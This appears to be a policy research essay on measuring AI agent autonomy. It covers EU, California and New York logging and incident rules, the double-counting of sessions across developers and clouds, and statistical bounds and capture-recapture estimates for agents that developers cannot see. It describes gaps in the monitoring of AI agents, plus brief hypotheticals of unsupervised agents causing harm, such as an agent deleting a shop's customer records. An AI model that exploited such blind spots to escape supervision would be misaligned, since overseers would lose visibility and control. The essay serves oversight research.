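The AI Act's most useful provision for measuring autonomy is Article 26, which applies to deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use AI systems in their work. Deployers of high-risk systems must keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and judging whether people can repay a loan.

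Deployers must also monitor the system and assign its oversight to competent people. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that an organisational chart isn't enough to prove oversight. A company should be able to name the reviewer, show what that person can decide and when they must intervene, and produce a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. For an agent that screens job applicants, this information would be far better evidence of autonomy than what the developer could guess from a prompt.

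These duties don't apply yet. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. If companies start logging only when the law requires it, the delay could also leave researchers without earlier records for comparison.

The logging duty depends on what the AI is used for. A recruitment company must keep logs even if it runs an open-weight model on its own server or has a zero-data-retention agreement with OpenAI. But the duty covers only logs under the company's control, so if another firm hosts the recruitment agent and holds its logs, the recruitment company may have little to keep.

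The larger limit is that the definition of high risk excludes most agents. It would almost certainly exclude the tax repair and most coding work, which accounts for much of the agent activity on Anthropic's API. The log provision also does not require deployers to send totals to anyone, so a researcher who wanted to know how often people overrule recruitment agents would have to ask each company.

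### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Before releasing such a model, the developer must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The developer doesn't have to report how people use the model afterwards.

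Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition includes a cyberattack or theft that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But the harm must come from a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. A developer would not have to report, for example, that an unsupervised agent had deleted a shop's customer records.

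SB 53 also covers the agents that developers run in-house. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential. Because they concern risk, they needn't include how long the agents work or how often staff intervene.

From January 2027, California will publish an annual report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. These totals will have the same weakness as counts of misuse alerts, since nobody will know how many agent sessions they came from. Enforcement is also modest, because the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) caps penalties at $1 million per violation and applies them only to developers above the revenue threshold.

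New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that amendments signed in March brought the act close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Large developers must also file a statement with their contact details and, if privately held, their ownership.

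According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, an incident report will contain little more than the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The department has broad power to make further rules and might use it to ask for more, but it would need a safety-related reason to request statistics on ordinary agents.

| Duty | ZDR customers | Resold models | Third-party scaffolds | Open-weight models |
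|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on developers | Covered, but the developer has little stored content | Covered, but the cloud holds the evidence | Covered as far as the developer knows about them | Covered above the threshold, mainly through public sources |
| EU logs kept by deployers, from December 2027 | Covered for high-risk uses | Covered for high-risk uses | Covered if the deployer controls the logs | Covered for high-risk uses |
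| Incident reports in California and, from January, New York | If the developer discovers the incident | If the developer discovers the incident | If the developer discovers the incident | Same, if the model is above the threshold |

As written, these laws cover all the kinds of use that developers cannot see. SB 53, for example, defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, which includes both resale and the release of weights. But a developer can report only what it knows, and a cloud company that merely resells a model has no duty under SB 53 to supply the missing information, because the law applies to whoever trained the model.

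### Why adding the counts together gives the wrong answer

Suppose regulators went further and required Developer A, Developer B and Cloud C to report each month how many agent sessions they handled and how many of those ran for more than 30 minutes without human involvement. Cloud C resells Developer A's model and runs its own copy of it.

A bank is a customer of all three companies and runs 10,000 sessions a month. In each session, Developer A's model plans for 12 minutes, Developer B's model writes code for 12 minutes, and the copy on Cloud C checks the code for 12 minutes, all without human intervention. Every other customer uses only one of the three companies.

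| | Sessions reported | Of which the bank's | Long sessions reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 50,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Developer B | 40,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Cloud C | 30,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Sum | 120,000 | 30,000 | 18,000 |

After duplicates are removed, 18% of sessions are long, compared with 15% in the summed reports. The bank's 10,000 sessions had been reported as 30,000, so the true total is 100,000 sessions.

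That is still wrong, because each company saw only 12 minutes of a 36-minute session. All 10,000 of the bank's sessions were long, which brings the total to 28,000 long sessions and the true share to 28%. To get this figure, someone has to join the three parts of each session.

The error can also produce a false trend. If the bank moved all its work to Developer A the next year and changed nothing else, Developer A would see whole sessions of 36 minutes. The three reports would add up to 100,000 sessions, 28,000 of them long. The published share would rise from 15% to 28%, although no agent was working with less supervision.

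To prevent such errors, the companies would need common rules on at least these points:

| Point to settle | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What counts as an agent | One company might count any request with a tool call, another only a series of them |
| When a session ends | A final message and an hour of silence would give different totals |
| What counts as human involvement | Some companies might include approvals from a rule the user saved earlier |
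| Who reports a request | Microsoft and Anthropic could both count the same use of Claude in Foundry |
| How to treat tests | A large evaluation could look like a surge in autonomous work |

Even with common rules, the bank's scaffold would have to send a random session identifier with every request so that the parts of each session could be linked. An independent body could then match the identifiers from the three reports without knowing that they belonged to a bank. It would also need the start and end times of each part, since monthly totals can't be matched.

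The US futures regulator, the CFTC, already does something similar. Chan and colleagues note that it collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so that it can combine their positions across accounts and brokers. It can compel brokers to supply this information. Nobody yet has the equivalent power over the makers of scaffolds, who would have to add the session identifier.

Secure aggregation, which hides each company's figure behind random numbers, would not help here because it would produce exactly 120,000 and conceal the duplicates in that total. The simplest way to get the right answer is to ask the bank, whose log could show 10,000 sessions of 36 minutes without any matching. A statistical office could ask a random sample of businesses for such totals and use them to correct the reports from developers and cloud providers.

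### Privacy, trade secrets and competition

Chan and colleagues take the privacy objection seriously. If agents do much of a person's shopping, correspondence and banking, a record of what the agents do is nearly a record of what the person does. Only a few companies provide most cloud computing, so monitoring their customers would mean monitoring much of society. A government could misuse such records, and a thief could steal them.

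Their answer is to limit how many records anyone can see and in how much detail. A researcher might get only totals, with random noise added to protect individuals, while an investigator with a compelling reason could request a particular log. They also suggest concentrating on businesses and high-risk tools rather than personal use. These limits would largely meet the objection for monthly totals but would help less with matched sessions, because even a random identifier can reveal a customer if only one bank runs 10,000 sessions of that kind.

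Companies may also object that usage figures are trade secrets because rivals could learn from them. California already exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the EU treats information sent under the Code as confidential. A regulator could handle usage figures the same way, which would protect the companies better than sharing the figures among themselves.

EU and US competition law also restrict exchanges of detailed, current sales information between rivals, because these can make it easier for them to avoid competing. The problem is worse when only a few developers pool their data, since even a combined total can reveal individual developers' figures. If only Developers A and B took part and published their total of 90,000 sessions, Developer A could subtract its own 50,000 and learn that Developer B had 40,000.

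An independent body could reduce the competition law risk by collecting the figures itself, publishing them several months late, and reporting the share of long sessions instead of the number. The Code of Practice already encourages developers to cooperate with one another and with companies that build on their models, including by agreeing to share information, as long as they protect sensitive data and comply with EU law. Competition law therefore seems more likely to determine who holds the data than to prevent developers from pooling it. A delay of a few months would matter little to a study of trends over several years, but it would make the figures much less useful to a regulator responding to a sudden change.

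## Could monitoring by developers ever give a full picture of autonomy trends?

Suppose a developer defines autonomous sessions as those that run for more than 30 minutes without human involvement, and announces that they have risen from 20% to 30% of its agent sessions in a year. How much this shows about agents in general depends on what the reader wants to know, since "a full picture" could mean at least four things.

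| Meaning | What a regulator would learn | What the developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| A count of all activity | How many autonomous sessions took place | Records of every session on every route |
| An unbiased estimate of the trend | How much the autonomous share changed | A representative sample, or knowledge of how the missing sessions differ |
| Firm bounds on the trend | The smallest and largest change that the records allow | The share of all sessions that it sees |
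| Early warning of new behaviour | That somebody has begun to use agents in a new way | One recognisable case among the sessions it sees |

Developers cannot produce a complete count. No developer receives records of its competitors' models, and even if all developers pooled their logs, local agents would be missing. The other three are easier to provide, but developers are much more likely to succeed with some than with others.

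### The argument that developers can't measure the trend

The case against an unbiased estimate has four premises:

1. An observer can measure a trend only with records of all the activity or of a representative sample.
2. Zero-retention contracts, cloud resale, third-party scaffolds and local models leave developers with neither.
3. The agents that developers can't see probably have a different degree of autonomy from the ones they can.
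4. No legal duty on developers would let them see local models.

If these premises are all true, developers can't measure the overall trend on their own, and new laws about developers won't change that. But there is a serious objection to each premise, and some premises are easier to defend than others.

### Can a biased sample still track a trend?

A developer's customers may be unusual but still change at the same pace as everyone else, in which case its logs would show the correct trend even though the level is wrong. For example, if the autonomous share in its logs is always ten percentage points above the true share, a rise from 40% to 50% in the logs means a rise from 30% to 40% overall.

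COVID-19 surveys in the United States show that a biased sample can get a trend wrong when the bias changes over time. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared official vaccination records with the Delphi-Facebook survey, which collected about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users. The survey's error in the share of adults with a first dose grew from a few percentage points in January 2021 to a 17-point overestimate by mid-May, so it exaggerated the speed of vaccination. A poll of about 1,000 people, with a panel recruited from a list of postal addresses, was 4.2 points too high.

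The pattern was similar in India. According to *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023), an international version of the Facebook survey with a typical sample of 25,000 was less accurate on vaccination than a designed survey of 2,700 people.

Bradley and colleagues explain such errors with a formula:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the share of the population in the sample, *σ* is the standard deviation of the quantity across the population, and *ρ* is the correlation between that quantity and being in the sample. Suppose half of all agent sessions are autonomous, so *σ* is 0.5, and a developer sees half of all sessions. If *ρ* is 0.1, the autonomous share in its logs is 5 percentage points too high. The error stays at 5 points if agent use grows tenfold and the developer still sees half of it. If *ρ* then rises to 0.2 because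 some cautious customers switch to zero retention, the autonomous share in the logs rises by 5 points even though no agent has become more autonomous.

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) defended the survey, which their group ran. They designed it to detect sudden changes, such as a local outbreak, and a bias that changes slowly does little harm for that purpose. They also found that in most states the survey's vaccination figures had a rank correlation of more than 0.8 with the official ones over time. This is weak support, because the number of people with a first dose can only go up, so any survey whose estimates kept rising would score well. Their result on illness is more convincing because reported cases both rose and fell, and the share of respondents who knew someone sick in their community followed them closely for much of the pandemic.

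The first premise is therefore too strong. An observer without a representative sample can still measure a trend if the sample's bias is steady. But a developer has little reason to believe that its bias is steady when it measures agent use. Anthropic's retention rules alone changed in June, September and November 2026, and each change could move customers into or out of its logs. The survey's critics and defenders could also check it against official vaccination records, but there is no such benchmark for agent use.

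### Which blind spots could close

Developers could recover much of what they now miss. They could score zero-retention requests for autonomy before discarding them, scaffold makers could send session identifiers, and cloud companies could report totals. The gaps are large now, since about 48% of Anthropic's revenue comes through clouds, but they result from contracts and product design, which companies can change. The second premise therefore describes 2026 and may not hold in 2030.

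A developer could also try to build a representative sample, which wouldn't require closing any gap completely. It could pick 1,000 business customers at random, including those with zero retention, and ask them for monthly totals from their own records. To include Bedrock customers, it would have to ask Amazon. Some customers would refuse, and if 400 did, the sample would be missing those least willing to talk about their agents.

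Local models are harder to monitor because users can remove telemetry from an open-source scaffold, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Both would still be true if a law required telemetry or banned new releases.

The law could place duties on others, such as the businesses that deploy agents, and a bank could report on its local agents as easily as on any others. This is the best objection to the fourth premise and a good reason for a regulator to look beyond developers. But the premise still holds, because the bank, not the developer, would be doing the monitoring.

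Researchers could also learn something about local agents without anyone's logs by using the code-scoring method that Cihon et al. propose, which would work on open-source scaffolds because their code is public. Scoring each new version of OpenClaw could show whether it was giving agents more freedom by default, but not how many people had installed the new version or changed its settings.

### Does hidden use differ from visible use?

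The evidence for the third premise is indirect and mixed. Banks with zero-retention contracts may supervise their agents more closely than average, while hobbyists who leave a local agent running overnight may supervise theirs less, and these differences might roughly cancel out. The SWE-chat sessions resembled those in Anthropic's logs, which could suggest that habits are similar everywhere, but most of the SWE-chat sessions also came from Claude Code.

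A developer that treats its logs as typical assumes that whether a session is visible has nothing to do with how autonomous it is. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, accept it when a well-understood random process determines what goes missing, as in an ideal randomised trial, but are sceptical when people's own choices do. In their example, economists observe wages only for people who have jobs. People tend to take jobs when the pay is good enough, so the missing wages are probably lower than the observed ones.

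Customers also choose zero retention or a local model for reasons connected with their work, so nobody has a good reason to assume that the agents developers can't see are like the ones they can. The argument that monitoring by developers can't give a full picture therefore holds even without proof that the two groups differ.

### Firm bounds

A developer can calculate the possible range of the true autonomous share without assuming anything about the sessions it can't see, as in the earlier example of zero retention. Economists call this partial identification. Let *s* be the share of all sessions, including those in every blind spot, that the developer sees, and let *a* be the autonomous share of the sessions it sees. The true share is at least *sa*, if no unseen session is autonomous, and at most *sa* + (1 − *s*), if all of them are.

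Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, derives the same bounds for any population with missing data. The width of the bounds equals the missing share, so a larger sample with the same share missing doesn't narrow them.

The bounds on a trend are wider, because the unseen sessions can change too. Suppose coverage stays the same while the visible share rises from *a*₁ to *a*₂. The worst case for a claimed rise is that every unseen session was autonomous at the start and none was at the end. The true share then changes by

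*s*(*a*₂ − *a*₁) − (1 − *s*)

This is above zero only if the visible share rises by more than (1 − *s*)/*s*.

| Coverage (*s*) | Width of the bounds in one year | Visible rise needed to be certain of a true rise |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 points | More than 100 points, which is impossible |
| 60% | 40 points | More than 66.7 points |
| 80% | 20 points | More than 25 points |
| 90% | 10 points | More than 11.1 points |
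| 95% | 5 points | More than 5.3 points |

A developer with 95% coverage could establish a fairly large trend without any assumptions, but one with 50% coverage could not do so for a trend of any size. If coverage changes between the two years, a rise is certain only when the lower bound in the second year is above the upper bound in the first, that is, when *s*₂*a*₂ > *s*₁*a*₁ + (1 − *s*₁).

Statisticians have long complained that such bounds are too wide. William Cochran and two colleagues suggested a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954. Manski reports that Cochran later considered the results too large to be useful. Manski replies that wide bounds are an honest description of what the data can establish. He also proposes a "law of decreasing credibility", which says that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

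The worst case, in which all hidden agents go from fully autonomous to fully supervised in a year, is implausible and far too pessimistic. Assuming that hidden agents change exactly as visible ones do would simplify the analysis, but it isn't justified either. A sensible analysis would assume something in between.

### Limiting how much the hidden part can change

One such assumption is that the autonomous share of unseen sessions changes by at most some amount *d* from one year to the next. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) calls this "bounded time variation" and credits it to Manski and Pepper. The paper notes that researchers often call an assumption an approximation without saying how far from the truth it might be. Researchers who choose a value for *d* have to specify how large that error could be.

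If the hidden share can change by at most *d* points a year, and the developer sees a fraction *s* of all use, then the overall share must have risen if the visible share rises by more than *d*(1 − *s*)/*s* points in a year. With a limit of 10 points, a developer with 50% coverage needs to see a rise of more than 10 points in its logs, and one with 80% coverage needs more than 2.5. This moderate assumption makes it fairly easy to establish a trend that would be impossible to establish without assumptions, provided that 10 points is a reasonable limit.

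A developer has a stake in the answer, so it might assume a convenient limit on how much hidden use has changed. It could instead publish how large a hidden change would overturn its conclusion. *Difference-in-Discontinuities* (2024), a paper on measuring the effects of policies, recommends a similar test. Suppose a developer can see 60% of use, and the autonomous share of that use rises from 30% to 42%. The overall autonomous share has then risen unless the share in hidden use fell by at least 18 points, because 0.6 × 12 = 0.4 × 18. Readers can accept the conclusion unless they think such a fall is likely, for example because they know of a large move to supervised local agents.

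Developers can also use outside data to narrow the bounds on the share of sessions that are autonomous. Suppose a developer sees 60% of sessions and half of those are autonomous, which puts the true share between 30% and 70%. A survey of deployers covers 70% of sessions, and the other 30% belong to businesses that refused to answer. If 30% of the surveyed sessions are autonomous, the survey puts the true share between 21% and 51%. Both ranges must hold, so the true share is between 30% and 51%. If the ranges didn't overlap, the developer and the survey would probably be using different definitions of a session or of human involvement.

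### When autonomous work moves out of sight

All these calculations become less reliable when users change how they access models. For example, a developer might see every session in the first year, but the customers with the most autonomous agents might switch to local models in the second.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 120 |
| All autonomous sessions | 20 | 36 |
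| Autonomous sessions that have moved out of sight | 0 | 24 |
| Sessions the developer sees | 100 | 96 |
| Autonomous sessions the developer sees | 20 | 12 |
| Autonomous share in the developer's logs | 20% | 12.5% |
| True autonomous share | 20% | 30% |

The developer reports that autonomy has fallen by more than a third, when it has actually risen by half. Its session count has barely changed, from 100 to 96, so the developer cannot tell from the count that a fifth of all sessions are now missing.

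If the developer somehow knew that its coverage had fallen to 80%, it could calculate bounds of 10% and 30% for the second year. The true figure is the upper bound. With these bounds, the developer would avoid a false announcement, but it still wouldn't know whether autonomy had risen or fallen.

Assuming a limit on how much the hidden share changes doesn't help here, because the first year has no hidden sessions to compare with. The developer could instead assume a limit on the difference between visible and hidden sessions in the same year. Dominitz and Manski describe this kind of limit for election polls, where the people who answer may prefer a different candidate from those who don't. In this example, 12.5% of the visible sessions and all of the hidden ones are autonomous. Almost anyone would have chosen a limit smaller than this 87.5-point gap, so their estimate would have excluded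 the true answer.

The developer could learn more by following the same customers over time. Suppose the customers who left had run 14 sessions in the first year, all autonomous. The customers who stayed ran the other 86, of which 6 (7%) were autonomous. In the second year, 12 of their 96 sessions (12.5%) were autonomous. Autonomy rose among the customers who stayed, and the overall figure fell only because the others had left.

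This comparison gives the right direction in the example, but it leaves out the customers who left, whose agents may be changing fastest. It can also mislead when customers leave only partly. If a bank moves its autonomous agents to its own servers and keeps its supervised ones on the developer's API, it will appear to the developer to have become more careful.

### Estimating the agents on nobody's list

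To calculate any of these bounds, a developer has to know its coverage, which requires knowing the total number of sessions or agents. Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate the size of a population they can't fully count. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second group and see how many carry a mark.

Two lists of agents could play the same role. Suppose a developer lists 400 agents that use its API, a large website lists 300 agents that visited it, and 60 agents are on both lists. One in five agents on the website's list is therefore also on the developer's. If that is true of agents in general, the developer's 400 are a fifth of the total, which makes 2,000:

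400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000

The lists contain 640 different agents, so the estimate implies that another 1,360 are on neither.

The result depends on conditions that agents are likely to violate. *Female sex workers population size estimation in Rwanda*, a public health study that used three lists, sets out the usual ones. The population must stay the same while researchers collect the lists, and researchers must be able to recognise anyone who appears on more than one. Every member must have the same nonzero chance of appearing on a given list, and being on one list must not affect the chance of being on another.

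A local agent that sorts files on a laptop cannot appear on either list. If 1,000 such agents exist, the lists still contain 400 and 300 agents with 60 in common, so the estimate is still 2,000, but the true total is 3,000. With 10,000 of them, the estimate would be the same and the true total would be 12,000. The method can estimate how many agents both lists missed by chance, but not how many could never have appeared on either.

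The estimate will also be wrong if being on one list changes an agent's chance of being on the other. If two competing developers compared their customers' agents, they would probably find little overlap, because most agents use only one developer's model. With 6 agents in common instead of 60, the estimate would rise to 20,000, although the small overlap would reflect competition rather than a large hidden population. The estimate would be too low if the companies that buy directly from a developer are also the ones whose agents websites can recognise. An overlap of 120, for example, would give an estimate of only 1,000.

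With a third list, statisticians can allow for some of these connections, but they have to choose which ones, and the choice can change the estimate a lot. *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* (Jones, Welton and colleagues, 2015) estimated how many people injected drugs in Bristol, England, from the records of treatment services, a needle exchange and a criminal justice team. The three lists named 2,450 people. Five of the paper's 11 statistical models fitted the data equally well, but they gave totals from 2,740 to 6,890.

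Jones and colleagues settled on an estimate of 2,770 after they restricted the treatment list to new patients who hadn't come from the criminal justice team, accounted for unstable housing and added data on drug-related deaths. The death data was useful because the authorities register deaths whether or not the person ever used a service. Agents have no equivalent register. An official survey of businesses might come closest, but it would miss hobbyists.

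Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, explain why more data can't settle such a disagreement. Every capture-recapture estimate rests on an assumption about how the people on no list relate to those on at least one, and researchers can't test that assumption using the lists. The paper advises researchers to publish no estimate if they can't justify an assumption for their data. That advice seems right for a total that includes local agents.

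The method can still work for things that interact with the outside world. In *Collaborative and privacy-preserving estimation of IP address space utilisation*, Zander, Andrew and Armitage developed a version in which several organisations combine private lists of internet addresses without revealing them to one another. They estimated that 1.2 billion addresses were in active use at the end of 2014. An active address exchanges traffic with other machines, so it has some chance of appearing on somebody's list. Developers, cloud providers and websites could use the same technique to estimate how many agents work online. To track autonomy, they would have to agree on which agents count as autonomous and make separate estimates for those agents and the rest.

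### The case for developer data

A developer's records are still the best available source for some questions about autonomy, partly because they contain so much detail about each session.

Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code. In 32% of cases the user wanted to supply missing technical information or a correction, which is clearly supervision. In 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. When Claude stopped by itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and only 11% of the stops were to get approval before acting. An outsider who counted every pause as a request for permission would badly misjudge how people and agents share control. A company that deploys agents could study its own sessions just as closely, but few companies have enough sessions to compare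 beginners with experts or easy tasks with hard ones.

A developer can also apply the same definitions to the same product for years. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so the company can follow one person's habits over hundreds of sessions. This helps it separate changes in behaviour from changes in who its customers are. Suppose new users let Claude approve its own actions in 20% of sessions and experienced users do so in 40%, roughly as the February study found. If the two groups are equally large and active, the overall figure is 30%. If the number of users then doubles and all the newcomers are beginners, it falls to 25%, although nobody has changed their habits. Someone with only the overall figure would see a fall in autonomy, but the developer knows how long each account has existed and can report the two groups separately.

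Developers can also run experiments. A developer could give a random half of its new users a setting that approves safe actions automatically, then compare how often each half interrupts the agent. Manski considers the missing-at-random assumption most credible when assignment is random, as it would be here. The experiment would show how the product's design affects supervision more firmly than passive observation can. The result would apply only to that product's users, but a finding about defaults could help explain trends elsewhere.

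Developers of closed models also get the earliest view of what the strongest models do. Their staff use new models before customers can, and open-weight models reach similar abilities some months later. Comparing what models can do with how people use them can itself give warning of rising autonomy. Anthropic notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. The first figure measures human working time and the second measures how long the agent ran, but Anthropic takes these figures, together with its other results, as evidence of a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could already handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, autonomy could rise quickly without any new model, and a developer would be well placed to see the rise begin.

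Early warning also requires far less coverage than measuring a trend. If a developer sees a share *s* of all customers and *k* unrelated customers adopt a new practice, the chance that it can see at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. For example, if ten unrelated companies start letting agents sign contracts without review, a developer that sees a fifth of all customers has an 89% chance of having at least one of the ten in its logs. If it sees half of all customers, the chance is 97% with just five such companies.

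The calculation assumes the new practice is equally likely to appear on any route. If it begins among people who run local models, the developer may see nothing until one of its own customers copies them. The developer must also recognise the case when it appears. Because the groups Anthropic publishes leave out rare practices, outsiders would hear about the first unreviewed contracts only if Anthropic chose to tell them.
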